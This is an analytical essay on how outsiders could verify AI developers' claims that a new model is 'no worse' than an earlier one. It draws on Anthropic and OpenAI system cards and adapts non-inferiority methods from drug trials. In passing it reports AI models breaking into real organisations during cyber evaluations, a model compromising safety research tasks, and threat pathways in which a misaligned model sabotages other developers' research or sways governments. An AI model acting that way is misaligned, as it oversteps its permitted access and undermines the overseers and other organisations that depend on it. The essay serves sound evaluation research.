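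Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4.8 is not close to automating AI research. It ran no new staff survey and carried over its two main findings from Mythos Preview, but it added new examples of Opus 4.8 making mistakes that a competent researcher wouldn't. Anthropic ranked the models using its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. For this launch Anthropic used 11 tests instead of the usual 25. The post *Over eight months of progress in two* had earlier estimated Mythos Preview's score at about 161 from one of Anthropic's graphs, which is how outsiders often have to get such figures. That estimate is nearly three points above the 158.3 Anthropic reported for this launch, a difference about as large as the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on the smaller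 set of tests, though the change of tests could explain the difference. Anthropic's index also includes internal benchmarks, so nobody can compare its scores directly with those on the public index.

The table gives some of the published results and what an outsider would have needed to repeat the comparison in May 2026.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Needed for a rerun, besides Mythos Preview |
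|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, no safeguards | 78.8% | 83.1% | Opus 4.8 without safeguards |
| Full working exploits of Firefox bugs, no safeguards | 8.8% | 70.8% | Opus 4.8 without safeguards, Anthropic's test setup |
| RNA design, median score | 6.84 | 8.98 | Dyno's unpublished data |
| Anthropic's capability index, 11 tests | 155.5 | 158.3 | Anthropic's internal tests |
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 97.98% | 97.23% | Anthropic's requests and grading rules |

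An ordinary customer could not reproduce any of these comparisons, but could run Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 side by side on public benchmarks with safeguards on. That is enough to check some claims in the same card. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier than Opus 4.7 to mislead with prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), but that its safeguards closed the gap. A customer could test this by attacking both models and comparing the results.

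Outsiders' lack of access matters less when the gap between models is large. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit eight times as often as Opus 4.8, and a moderate grading error wouldn't reverse that. Outside analysis also supports the view that Mythos Preview was unusually strong at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed the model around seven months ahead of the trend. In biology, the differences are small and depend more on Anthropic's judgement, so outsiders would learn more from rerunning those tests.

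### The risks that came with general access

Anthropic acknowledges a different weakness in its claim about misalignment. It concluded that Opus 4.8 doesn't raise the risk "beyond what was assessed" for Mythos Preview, because the new model is less capable than Mythos Preview and behaves at least as well as Opus 4.7. But the assessment of Mythos Preview concerned a model with few users. General access gives a misaligned model two more ways to cause a catastrophe. It could undermine research at other AI developers or influence decisions inside major governments.

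Anthropic numbers these pathways 7 and 8. If r₁ to r₈ stand for the risk along each one, the comparison with Mythos Preview covers only r₁ to r₆. Opus 4.8 could be no worse on each of those six and still carry more risk in total:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈ > r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆, whenever r₇ + r₈ > 0

For the last two risks, Anthropic switched its reference model to Opus 4.7, which had been its most capable general-access model until Opus 4.8. It argued that Opus 4.8 was not enough of an advance on Opus 4.7 to raise these risks significantly. It also argued that Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to sabotage anyone's work, that Anthropic's terms forbid rival developers from using its models for such research, and that governments adopt new technology cautiously. It rated monitoring as only a weak protection because it sees much less of what happens on other organisations' systems than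 on its own.

The switch is reasonable, and it makes the claim easier to check because outsiders could use Opus 4.7. But "no riskier than Mythos Preview" then covers only part of the risk. The overall rating of "very low" also depended on the separate argument about pathways 7 and 8, which relied partly on what Anthropic called "very lightweight assessments" of how models behave when they work for other developers or governments.

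The biological comparison doesn't have this gap. Anthropic had judged that the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would remain low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. So the earlier rating already covered the conditions in which people would use Opus 4.8.

The public still cannot repeat the comparison, although access has changed since May. Anthropic has released two successors, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking, and Epoch AI uses its findings about one as a guide to the other. That is reasonable for a rough estimate of capability, but not for checking a particular Mythos Preview score, and even less for checking how often Mythos Preview misbehaved.

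### What outsiders could reproduce for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The CAISS researchers compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because the results depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer.

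Even if Anthropic opened both models to everyone, a tester who lacked the software that managed the model's long tasks, or the money to let it work for as long as Anthropic did, would probably get a lower score than Anthropic did and wouldn't know how much lower. Simula reports that OpenAI and Google have similar practices, and that Anthropic provides more information than they do on how its models compare with others.

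The same card includes an outside comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. The CAISS researchers complained that this finding appeared with little emphasis beneath a reassuring headline, along with declines in resisting prompt injection and in handling conversations about self-harm. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The institute's result is useful evidence that access matters, because a reader with only Anthropic's summary would have had no reason to expect such a large change.

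Whether a model is "no worse than before" can also depend on which earlier model is the reference. In September, Anthropic reported that its automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. The claim is therefore true relative to Mythos 5, which few outsiders could use without its safeguards, but not relative to Opus 5, which the public could use. If Anthropic had reported only the comparison with Mythos 5, outsiders would have found it hard to notice that the other was missing.

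### Model 1 and Model 2

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, which disclosed two models that outsiders had never used (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely even inside the company. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable".

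According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, for generating data and for agentic work (longer tasks that the model does by itself). The preservation promise extends only to unreleased models in significant internal use, so it should cover Model 2 but may not cover Model 1.

Even the size of Model 2's lead is hard to determine from the published figures, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2 leads by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index, which he equates with about a month of progress. On CoBench, a test built from problems that arose and were solved inside Anthropic, Model 2 found the root cause in 62.8% of cases, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic trained it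 for internal work rather than general skills.

Anthropic removed from CoBench the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which lowers Mythos Preview's score more than the other models' scores. Model 2's advantage over Mythos Preview is therefore probably smaller than eight percentage points on the full set of problems. Anthropic can calculate the difference, but outsiders can't because they don't have access to the problems or to Model 2.

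An internal model of this kind could make future comparator claims very easy to satisfy. If a developer keeps its strongest model private, it can truthfully say that each public release "does not advance our capability frontier". The public frontier would still move with every release, and outsiders couldn't see how far ahead the private model was. Anthropic didn't argue this way for Opus 5, which it compared with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it has now published a risk analysis of Model 2, and its policy uses the models it has publicly analysed as the bar for deciding when a new model needs a fresh analysis.

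The analysis of Model 2 would not firmly support such a claim either. Axios quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones, because the company's most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models. The assessment also concerns a model used inside Anthropic, under Anthropic's monitoring. Comparing a public model with Model 2 would raise the same question about general access that arose for Opus 4.8.

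### The developers' reasons

Misuse is the best reason for keeping a model like Mythos Preview from the public. A model that can break into major operating systems would be dangerous if anyone could buy access to it, and letting outsiders check a safety claim wouldn't justify that risk. Misuse is a weaker reason to exclude a small number of vetted testers, and Anthropic did admit some. But testing is also risky. After its models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations run in other companies' environments, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain security practices.

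The risk of misuse can't justify withdrawing a model that is weaker than a newer one still on sale and has equally good safeguards, because an attacker would use the newer one. So for most retired models, the developer needs another reason for the withdrawal.

The usual reason outsiders cannot run the reference model is cost. A developer that offers a model to the public has to keep it loaded on expensive processors even if hardly anyone uses it. This is a convincing reason not to serve dozens of old models indefinitely, but a safety comparison needs the reference model only for days or weeks, and the developer has often just run it for its own system card. Outsiders face costs too. Mowshowitz noted that a token from Mythos Preview costs five times as much as one from Opus 4.6, so a small research group could not afford some tests even with full access.

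Theft of a powerful model's weights is a serious risk, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards and nobody could take it back. Developers therefore have good reason not to hand out copies, but this risk has little bearing on API access, where the weights stay on the developer's computers. Competitors can train their own models to imitate answers from an API, but a developer that sells millions of answers a day from its current models adds little to that risk by letting a tester collect a few thousand from an old one.

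Trade secrets are harder to assess, since an outsider can't judge the value of a secret without knowing it. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, partly to prevent misuse and partly for commercial reasons. It told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release, which is ordinary research practice. Mowshowitz suggests other possible motives for withholding Model 2, including that it might be too dangerous to release or might help competitors catch up.

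Secrecy explains why customers can't use Model 2, but an outside reviewer bound to confidentiality could still examine it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an external review of the risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it didn't request one in August and thinks it should at least do so next time.

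## How much worse still counts as no worse

A developer that has both models still has to decide which results count as "no worse". In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, Luna. OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that Sol performed "comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" to the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on most kinds of disallowed content.

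"No significant difference" is a weak standard. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the two models were equally safe. Unsurprising results don't show that the models are equally safe, because the test may have been too small to reveal a difference.

Suppose Heron 1 gives unsafe answers to 2 of 50 prompts (4%) and Heron 2 to 5 of 50 (10%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests) runs from 4 points better to 16 points worse. It includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. With the same rates on 1,000 prompts each, the interval would run from about 4 to 8 points worse, and the difference would be significant. Because smaller tests make real differences harder to detect, a developer that wanted to find no significant difference would have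 a reason to test fewer prompts.

OpenAI's card reports that in tests for users under 18, the share of acceptable answers to prompts about eating disorders rose from 63.5% for the June model to 80.8% for Sol. OpenAI wrote that it saw no statistically significant differences in this group of tests. If that finding includes the eating disorder prompts, the test was too small or too noisy to distinguish a 17-point improvement from chance, and it could have missed a worsening of about the same size.

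### The non-inferiority test

Medical statisticians deal with this by reversing the starting assumption. A non-inferiority test assumes that the new product is unacceptably worse, and the developer has to produce enough data to reject that. If p_r is the reference model's rate of unsafe answers, p_n is the new model's rate and d is the margin, the two hypotheses are:

Null hypothesis: p_n − p_r ≥ d

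Alternative: p_n − p_r < d

Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain the decision rule. The tester fixes the margin d in advance, runs both products, and calculates the 95% confidence interval for the difference. The new product passes if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. For unsafe answers, the upper end of the interval for p_n − p_r must be below d. A model that is worse by exactly d then has a 2.5% chance of passing.

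The table shows how the two kinds of test can disagree when the margin is 1 percentage point.

| Interval for the worsening, in points | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 to 0.7 | No significant difference | Pass |
| −0.3 to 1.1 | No significant difference | Fail |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | Significantly worse | Pass |
| 1.2 to 2.6 | Significantly worse | Fail |

In the second row, a developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" without having ruled out a worsening of more than 1 point. In the third row, the new model is certainly a little worse but still passes. Schumi and Wittes point out that a new drug can be "non-inferior" and "inferior" in the same trial. This is consistent because the margin allows a small loss. But a reader told only that the model passed wouldn't know about the loss, so the developer should publish the interval as well.

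Failing the test doesn't show that the claim is false. In the second row, the true worsening could be zero. The data refute "worse by no more than 1 point" only when the lower end of the interval is above 1, as in the last row.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the test, because it is hard to show that the data didn't influence the choice.

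### How many prompts the test needs

The number of prompts per model is roughly:

n = (z_a + z_b)² [p_r(1 − p_r) + p_n(1 − p_n)] / d²

z_a depends on the accepted chance of passing a model that is worse by d, and z_b depends on the chance of passing a model that is truly as good as the reference. For the usual choices of 2.5% and 80%, z_a is 1.96, z_b is 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance.

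If both models give unsafe answers 5% of the time and the margin is 1 point, the brackets come to 0.095 and d² is 0.0001, so n is about 7,460. With a margin of 5 points, n is about 300. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts.

| Unsafe rate of both models | Margin | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 300 |
| 5% | 1 point | 7,460 |
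| 5% | 0.5 points | 29,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points (a doubling) | 15,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points (a rise of one fifth) | 392,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 points (a doubling) | 157,000 |

Rare harms take many more prompts to test, as the last three rows show. To rule out a rise of one fifth, a tester needs 7,460 prompts if the harm occurs in 5% of answers, but 392,000 if it occurs in 0.1%. Testers often see no cases of the rarest harms. A model that gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%, so two models with perfect scores may not be equally safe.

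Developers can make failures more common in a test by choosing harder prompts. OpenAI built the tests in its August card around cases that its existing models handled badly, partly because scores on its older tests were already close to the maximum. A smaller test can then detect a difference between models, but the scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so a 1-point rise on these prompts can't be converted directly into a number of harmful answers in ChatGPT.

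These figures also assume that the new model is exactly as safe as the reference. If its true rate is 5.5% instead of 5%, the new model is still within the 1-point margin, but the developer needs about 31,200 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing. If its true rate is 4.5%, about 3,200 prompts per model are enough.

A claim that covers several kinds of harm needs even more data. With eight categories and an 80% chance of passing each, a model that is exactly as safe as the reference would pass all eight only 17% of the time, assuming the results are independent. To raise that chance to 80%, the developer would need about 14,300 prompts in each category, with a 5% unsafe rate and a 1-point margin.

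Running thousands of automated prompts is cheap compared with enrolling thousands of patients in a clinical trial. But tests that need experts to write the questions or volunteers to work in a laboratory can't reach samples that large. On those tests, a developer may be unable to show that a new model is "no worse" within a small margin, even if it's true.

### Where drug regulators get the margin

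The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to derive a margin in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The FDA usually accepts non-inferiority trials when giving patients a placebo would be unethical because an effective drug already exists. A company then compares its new drug with the existing one and has to infer that the new drug would have beaten a placebo.

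The FDA uses two margins. M1 is the whole effect the existing drug is assumed to have in the new trial. If the new drug is worse by less than M1, it has at least some effect. M2 is the largest loss doctors would accept. It can't be larger than M1 and is usually much smaller, since a drug that kept only a small part of the old drug's benefit would be a poor replacement.

The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier placebo-controlled trials of an older drug, streptokinase, together suggested that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval that started at 2.1. The FDA took the cautious end, 2.1, as M1. It then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

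The FDA used relative margins for later drugs of this type because death rates were falling, which would have made a fixed margin in percentage points too generous. Tenecteplase had to be shown to carry less than 1.14 times the death risk of its comparator, and the upper limit for that ratio in its trial was 1.104. The same choice between fixed and relative margins arises for AI models. If a reference model gives unsafe answers 17% of the time, a margin of one percentage point allows a relative increase of about 6%. If its unsafe rate is 1%, the same margin allows the rate to double.

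Statisticians disagree about M2. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to it in comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, calling the choice of how much effect to preserve subjective and often poorly understood. It wanted M1 to be enough to show that a drug works. That is reasonable if the only question is whether the new drug is better than nothing. But someone who says that a product is "no worse" has promised more than that, and has to say how large a loss would be acceptable.

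### What could play the part of M1 for a safety score

The FDA guidance does not cover setting margins for safety, as it states at the start. But the logic of M1 could still apply. For example, M1 could be the whole effect of the reference model's safety training. Suppose Heron 1 gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests, and a version without safety training gives them to 85%. M1 would then be 80 percentage points, though outsiders could rarely measure it.

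Keeping half of the effect, as the FDA required for reteplase, would give a margin of 40 points. Heron 2 could then answer 45% of harmful requests and count as "no worse" than a model that answered 5%, which is absurd. To avoid a similar result for antibiotics, whose effects are often very large, the FDA commonly uses margins of 10 to 15 points instead of half the effect. The European Medicines Agency says more generally that a drug's large advantage over placebo doesn't make a large loss acceptable. For a safety score, meeting M1 shows only that the new model's safety training has some effect, so how much worse is acceptable has to depend mostly on M2.

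Another candidate for M1 is the distance between the reference model's risk and the highest acceptable risk. This is the better upper bound when a developer has set a limit on risk and knows the reference model's risk, but developers rarely have either value on the scale of a test score.

Both candidates assume the reference model is a good standard. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* warns that comparing two new therapies that both have little evidence behind them usually teaches us little. An AI model that has been on sale for two months may not be much better established than its successor.

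For M2, the European draft is a more useful starting point than the FDA guidance because it covers safety directly. It defines "non-inferior safety" as ruling out an unacceptably large increase in the risk of a side effect, and bases the margin on how much extra risk is acceptable. A language model developer could measure that extra risk by counting extra harmful answers. If people send 100,000 harmful requests of some kind a month, a 1-point margin allows 1,000 more harmful answers. If the developer would accept only 10 more, the margin must be 0.01 points. At a 5% unsafe rate, the formula requires about 75 million prompts per model.

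Regulators differ on what to do when the right margin is impossible to test. The FDA is fairly accommodating, noting that in large heart trials companies seldom have to preserve more than half of the old drug's effect, because smaller margins would usually make the trials too big. The European draft calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin because a trial can achieve it, and says the company should admit that it can't show what it wanted to show. The stricter view suits safety claims better. A developer that can rule out only a 5-point worsening should say so and let readers decide whether that is reassuring.

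The two regulators also differ on whether other benefits can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows this if, for example, the new drug has fewer serious side effects. The European agency doesn't accept benefits that the company only expects when it plans the trial, and wants the company to test them separately. OpenAI reports that Sol makes about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. That improvement may well justify a small increase in some kinds of disallowed content. But this would be an argument that Sol is better overall, and wouldn't make it "no worse" on the content that had become less safe.

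### OpenAI's results for August 2026

OpenAI reports the share of answers that were not unsafe, so a score of 0.967 means 3.3% were unsafe. It ran these tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. The table converts the scores to unsafe rates for Sol and the two previous versions of GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Category | May version | June version | Sol, August | OpenAI's verdict on Sol against June |
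|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% | Comparable |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% | Comparable |
| Extremism | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.4% | Comparable |
| Hate | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% | Comparable |
| Self-harm | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | Comparable |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% | 6.1% | 7.8% | Comparable |
| Gore | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% | Not comparable |
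| Other sexual content | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% | Not comparable |

OpenAI gives neither a margin nor the number of prompts for these tests. The web version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), does give the number of questions in a virology test (350).

For violent illicit behaviour, the unsafe rate rose by 0.8 percentage points. If OpenAI used 1,000 prompts per model and the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from 0.9 points better to 2.5 points worse. Sol would then pass with a margin of 3 points but not 2. The data would be compatible with both no change and a rise of nearly three quarters in the unsafe rate. If the observed difference stayed at 0.8 points, OpenAI would need about 68,000 prompts per model to pass with a 1-point margin.

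The real tests may have been smaller than that. If OpenAI marked each prompt once, every score must be a whole number of answers divided by the number of prompts. The smallest test that fits all six scores for violent illicit behaviour, including those for Luna and two older models, has 392 prompts. On a test of that size, the June model would have given 13 unsafe answers and Sol 16, and the interval would reach 3.4 points worse.

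The same arithmetic for extremism gives a test of 53 prompts, with 3 unsafe answers from the June model and 5 from Sol. The interval then runs from Sol being about 6 points better to 14 points worse. OpenAI would be correct to report "no statistically significant difference", but the test could hardly have supported a claim that Sol was no worse. These are the smallest sizes that fit, and OpenAI may have used larger sets or marked each prompt several times, which would narrow the intervals. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the numbers.

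OpenAI reported that Sol was worse on gore and sexual content, and described extra protections against graphic sexual material in ChatGPT. It also reported that the share of acceptable replies about self-harm in simulated long conversations fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, which it called a statistically significant regression. It said it had seen no such decline in trials with real users and would keep monitoring. But in the categories that OpenAI called comparable, readers can't tell whether the models performed similarly or the test was too small to detect a difference.

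### When only the reference score is public

Outsiders who can't run the reference model have data for only one side of the comparison. Suppose a developer published an unsafe rate of 4% for Heron 1, based on 300 prompts. That figure has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 1.8% and 6.2%.

An outsider can test Heron 2 as often as they like, but this doesn't make the figure for Heron 1 any more precise. The standard error (the usual measure of chance variation) of the difference is:

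√[p_r(1 − p_r)/n_r + p_n(1 − p_n)/n_n]

where n_r and n_n are the numbers of prompts for the reference and new models. As n_n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays where it was. Even after a million prompts, the outsider's interval for the difference would be about 2.2 points wide on each side.

With a margin of 1 point, Heron 2 would pass only if it scored below about 2.8%, and the outsider could refute the claim only if the model scored above about 7.2%. Any score in between, including exactly 4%, would neither confirm nor refute the claim. For a tied score to pass, the developer's figure would have to come from at least 1,475 prompts, however many the outsider used. If the developer doesn't publish its number of prompts, the outsider can't work out how uncertain the comparison is.

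A company testing a new drug is in a better position than the outsider because it can give the existing drug to some patients in the same trial, so only the placebo results have to come from the past. The outsider has to use past results for the reference model and assume constancy, meaning that Heron 1 would still get the published score today.

Results for each prompt would help a great deal. Models from the same developer probably tend to fail on many of the same prompts, so part of the chance variation comes from which prompts the tester happened to choose. When both models answer the same prompts, that part cancels out. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, build this into a non-inferiority test for machine-learning models. For a simple unsafe rate, the variance of the difference becomes:

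[p_r(1 − p_r) + p_n(1 − p_n) − 2c] / n

where c is the covariance, which is larger the more the two models fail on the same prompts.

Suppose each model gave unsafe answers to 12 of the same 300 prompts, and both failed on 10 of the same ones. Their results then differ on only four prompts, two in each direction. An outsider who knew only the totals would have to allow a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.1 percentage points on the difference between the models. With the result for each prompt, the margin falls to about 1.3 points, which is smaller than unlimited testing of Heron 2 alone could achieve. These figures are rough because the results differ on so few prompts. The gain would be small if the models failed on different prompts.

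Hong and colleagues also warn about clustered data. Ten rewordings of one harmful request provide less information than ten unrelated requests, because a model that refuses one will often refuse the rest. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, 100 such groups of ten provide only about as much information as 180 independent prompts. A tester who treated all 1,000 prompts as independent would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be. The problem could affect OpenAI's simulated conversations, because the score is the share of acceptable messages and each conversation contains several messages.

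### Ten small steps

Even a strict test can let safety decline over several releases if developers compare each model only with the one before. Suppose the first model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time and each new release may be worse by up to 1 percentage point. After ten releases the rate could be 15%, although every model was "no worse" than its predecessor. In general, if the first model's rate is p₀ and each release may add up to d, the rate after k releases can reach p₀ + kd. A relative margin compounds, so if each release may be worse by one fifth, ten releases could take the rate from 5% to 31%.

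This loss is called creep, or "biocreep" in drug trials. The worst case is unlikely if each comparison is a proper non-inferiority test, since a model that is worse by the full margin passes only 2.5% of the time. Smaller losses are more likely to pass, especially in large tests. With 7,460 prompts per model, a release truly worse by half a point has about a 28% chance of passing a 1-point margin, so ten passes in a row would be extremely unlikely. With 100,000 prompts, each release would pass more than 95% of the time, and all ten would pass about 87% of the time. The unsafe rate would then have doubled from 5% to 10%. More data doesn't prevent creep, because these losses really are within the margin.

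*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of drug trials to see how often creep occurs. The simulations varied how good the new drugs were, which older drug served as the comparator, and whether its effect changed from one trial to the next. Creep was rare except when the older drug's effect changed, that is, when constancy failed. This is somewhat reassuring for AI too, because some new products will be better than the ones they replace. For example, OpenAI's unsafe rate for violent illicit behaviour fell from 9.9% with GPT-5.3 Instant to 4.1% with Sol.

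However, Everson-Stewart and Emerson were concerned with a more extreme outcome, in which regulators end up accepting a useless or harmful drug. In the Heron example, a model without safety training gave unsafe answers 85% of the time. If a series of models went from 5% to 15%, the last one would keep 70 of the original 80 points of benefit. That wouldn't count as creep by this standard, although users would get three times as many unsafe answers. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials (2015)* uses a stricter standard, under which a new drug has to preserve a set share of the established drug's effect. Even if that share were 80%, the model at 15% would qualify, because it keeps 87.5% of the benefit.

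Other research on drug trials is less reassuring. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concluded that the margins researchers choose do not prevent treatment effects from declining on average. It suggests that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. A review of heart trials, *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, found that comparisons of stents and heart valves often allowed relative margins above 1.5. If three successive devices each raised the rate of bad outcomes by a factor of 1.5, the rate would more than triple.

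Mistakes in running a trial can further raise the risk that an inferior drug passes. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, that risk can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the two groups become more alike. The inferior drug may then become the standard for the next trial. Something similar could happen in a test of an AI service if some requests meant for the new model go to the old one.

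OpenAI's table shows a short decline of this kind. The unsafe rate for sexual content involving minors was 0.9% for the May version, 6.1% for the June version and 7.8% for Sol. OpenAI's verdict of "comparable" covers only the change from the June version to Sol. The rate has risen by 6.9 percentage points since the May version. But two older models in the same table had rates of 12.8% and 17.1%, so Sol is also much better than the models of a few releases ago. One decline in one category doesn't show that OpenAI's models are getting less safe, but it does show that the verdict depends heavily on which earlier model is used for comparison.

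The usual remedy is to keep a fixed anchor. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo trials, not only on its result in a later comparison with another drug. An AI developer would choose one model snapshot as the anchor and require every later release to be no worse than it by more than a margin d. If the anchor's rate is 5% and the margin is 1 point, the tenth release's rate can still be no higher than 6%. Comparing each model with its predecessor as well would help the developer notice a sudden drop in safety.

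Testing all the versions together also avoids creep. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this for shorter courses of treatment by including every length in the same trial, so researchers don't have to shorten the standard course step by step. OpenAI already includes several older models in its tables and could state a margin for each.

An anchor can become outdated. If the first model was poor, later ones could lose most of their improvements and still pass, so the developer should move the anchor when a safer model appears, but never to a less safe one. The developer also has to keep the anchor's exact snapshot, because an anchor that is always the latest version of an old model, like the references in OpenAI's tables, can also become less safe over time. Outsiders may have no access to the anchor, and if its published score is based on 300 prompts, they would have the same 2.2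 points of uncertainty in every later comparison.

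## Whether the test could have shown a difference

Even with a strict margin and thousands of prompts, a test can't show whether a new model is as safe as the previous one if safe and unsafe models would get the same score. Suppose every prompt is so mild that even a badly trained model answers it harmlessly. Heron 1 and Heron 2 would both score 100%, and Heron 2 would pass even if its safety training had failed.

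This test lacks what drug regulators call assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline for the US, the European Union and Japan, defines it as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial demonstrates this ability when it finds a difference, but not when it finds none, because two drugs look alike both when they work equally well and when neither works. Under US rules since 1985, companies that want to show similarity should assess whether their study could have detected a difference. The FDA's 2016 guidance adds that the difference must be of a specified size.

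A non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group, so the evidence that it could have detected a difference between treatments (its assay sensitivity) has to come from earlier trials, which must have regularly shown that the comparator beats a placebo. For depression, anxiety and pain, even well-run trials of effective drugs often fail to show this, so similar results for two such drugs may mean little.

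The new trial must also resemble the earlier ones closely enough for the comparator to have the same effect as before. This is the constancy assumption, and it can fail even if the drug hasn't changed. ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Doctors have since added beta blockers and spironolactone to the standard treatment, and the FDA says it isn't known whether ACE inhibitors would have the same effect when added to those drugs.

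### Why a careless test helps the "no worse" claim

Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a trial with randomisation so badly botched that half of each group gets the new drug and half gets the old one. The groups would show no difference, so a company trying to show that its drug is better would fail, while one trying to show that its drug is no worse would very probably succeed, even if the drug were inferior.

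More ordinary faults also bring the two groups' results closer together, for example when patients skip their pills, take other medicines with the same effect or are misdiagnosed. Someone who hopes to find no difference therefore has less reason to run a careful trial than someone who hopes to find one.

In a test of AI models, the grader can cause this. Suppose it catches a share s of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, and that these shares are the same for both models. With p_r and p_n as the true unsafe rates of the reference and new models, the measured difference is:

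(s − f)(p_n − p_r)

If the grader catches 60% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a true worsening of 1.5 percentage points is measured as about 0.8 points. With enough prompts, Heron 2 would pass a 1-point margin that it should fail. Such errors don't change which model ranks as safer, but they shrink the measured gap, and the margin is a limit on that gap. If the grader flagged answers at random, the measured gap between any two models would be about zero.

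The FDA points out that errors which only add random variation make the test harder to pass, because they widen the confidence interval. A developer that wants to pass therefore has good reason to use many prompts and a consistent grader, but less reason to use a strict grader.

### Scores at the ceiling and the floor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the company's standard set of disallowed requests as "relatively saturated", because recent models score almost perfectly on it. OpenAI said the set no longer usefully showed incremental changes in safety. It planned to stop publishing those results and switched to its Production Benchmarks, a harder set of multi-turn conversations.

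Models can reach the maximum score on harder test sets too. In March 2026, GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant all scored 100% on the biology prompts in the Production Benchmarks. These scores are reassuring about those prompts, but they can't show which of the three models is safest on harder ones.

A test can also be so hard that every model does badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) in which an attacker keeps adapting, and OpenAI reports the worst case. To pass a scenario, the model must answer safely every time, and the grader must never wrongly flag a safe answer. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a perfectly safe model that gives 50 answers per scenario would fail about 39% of the scenarios (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The measured differences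 between models would also be about 39% smaller than the real ones.

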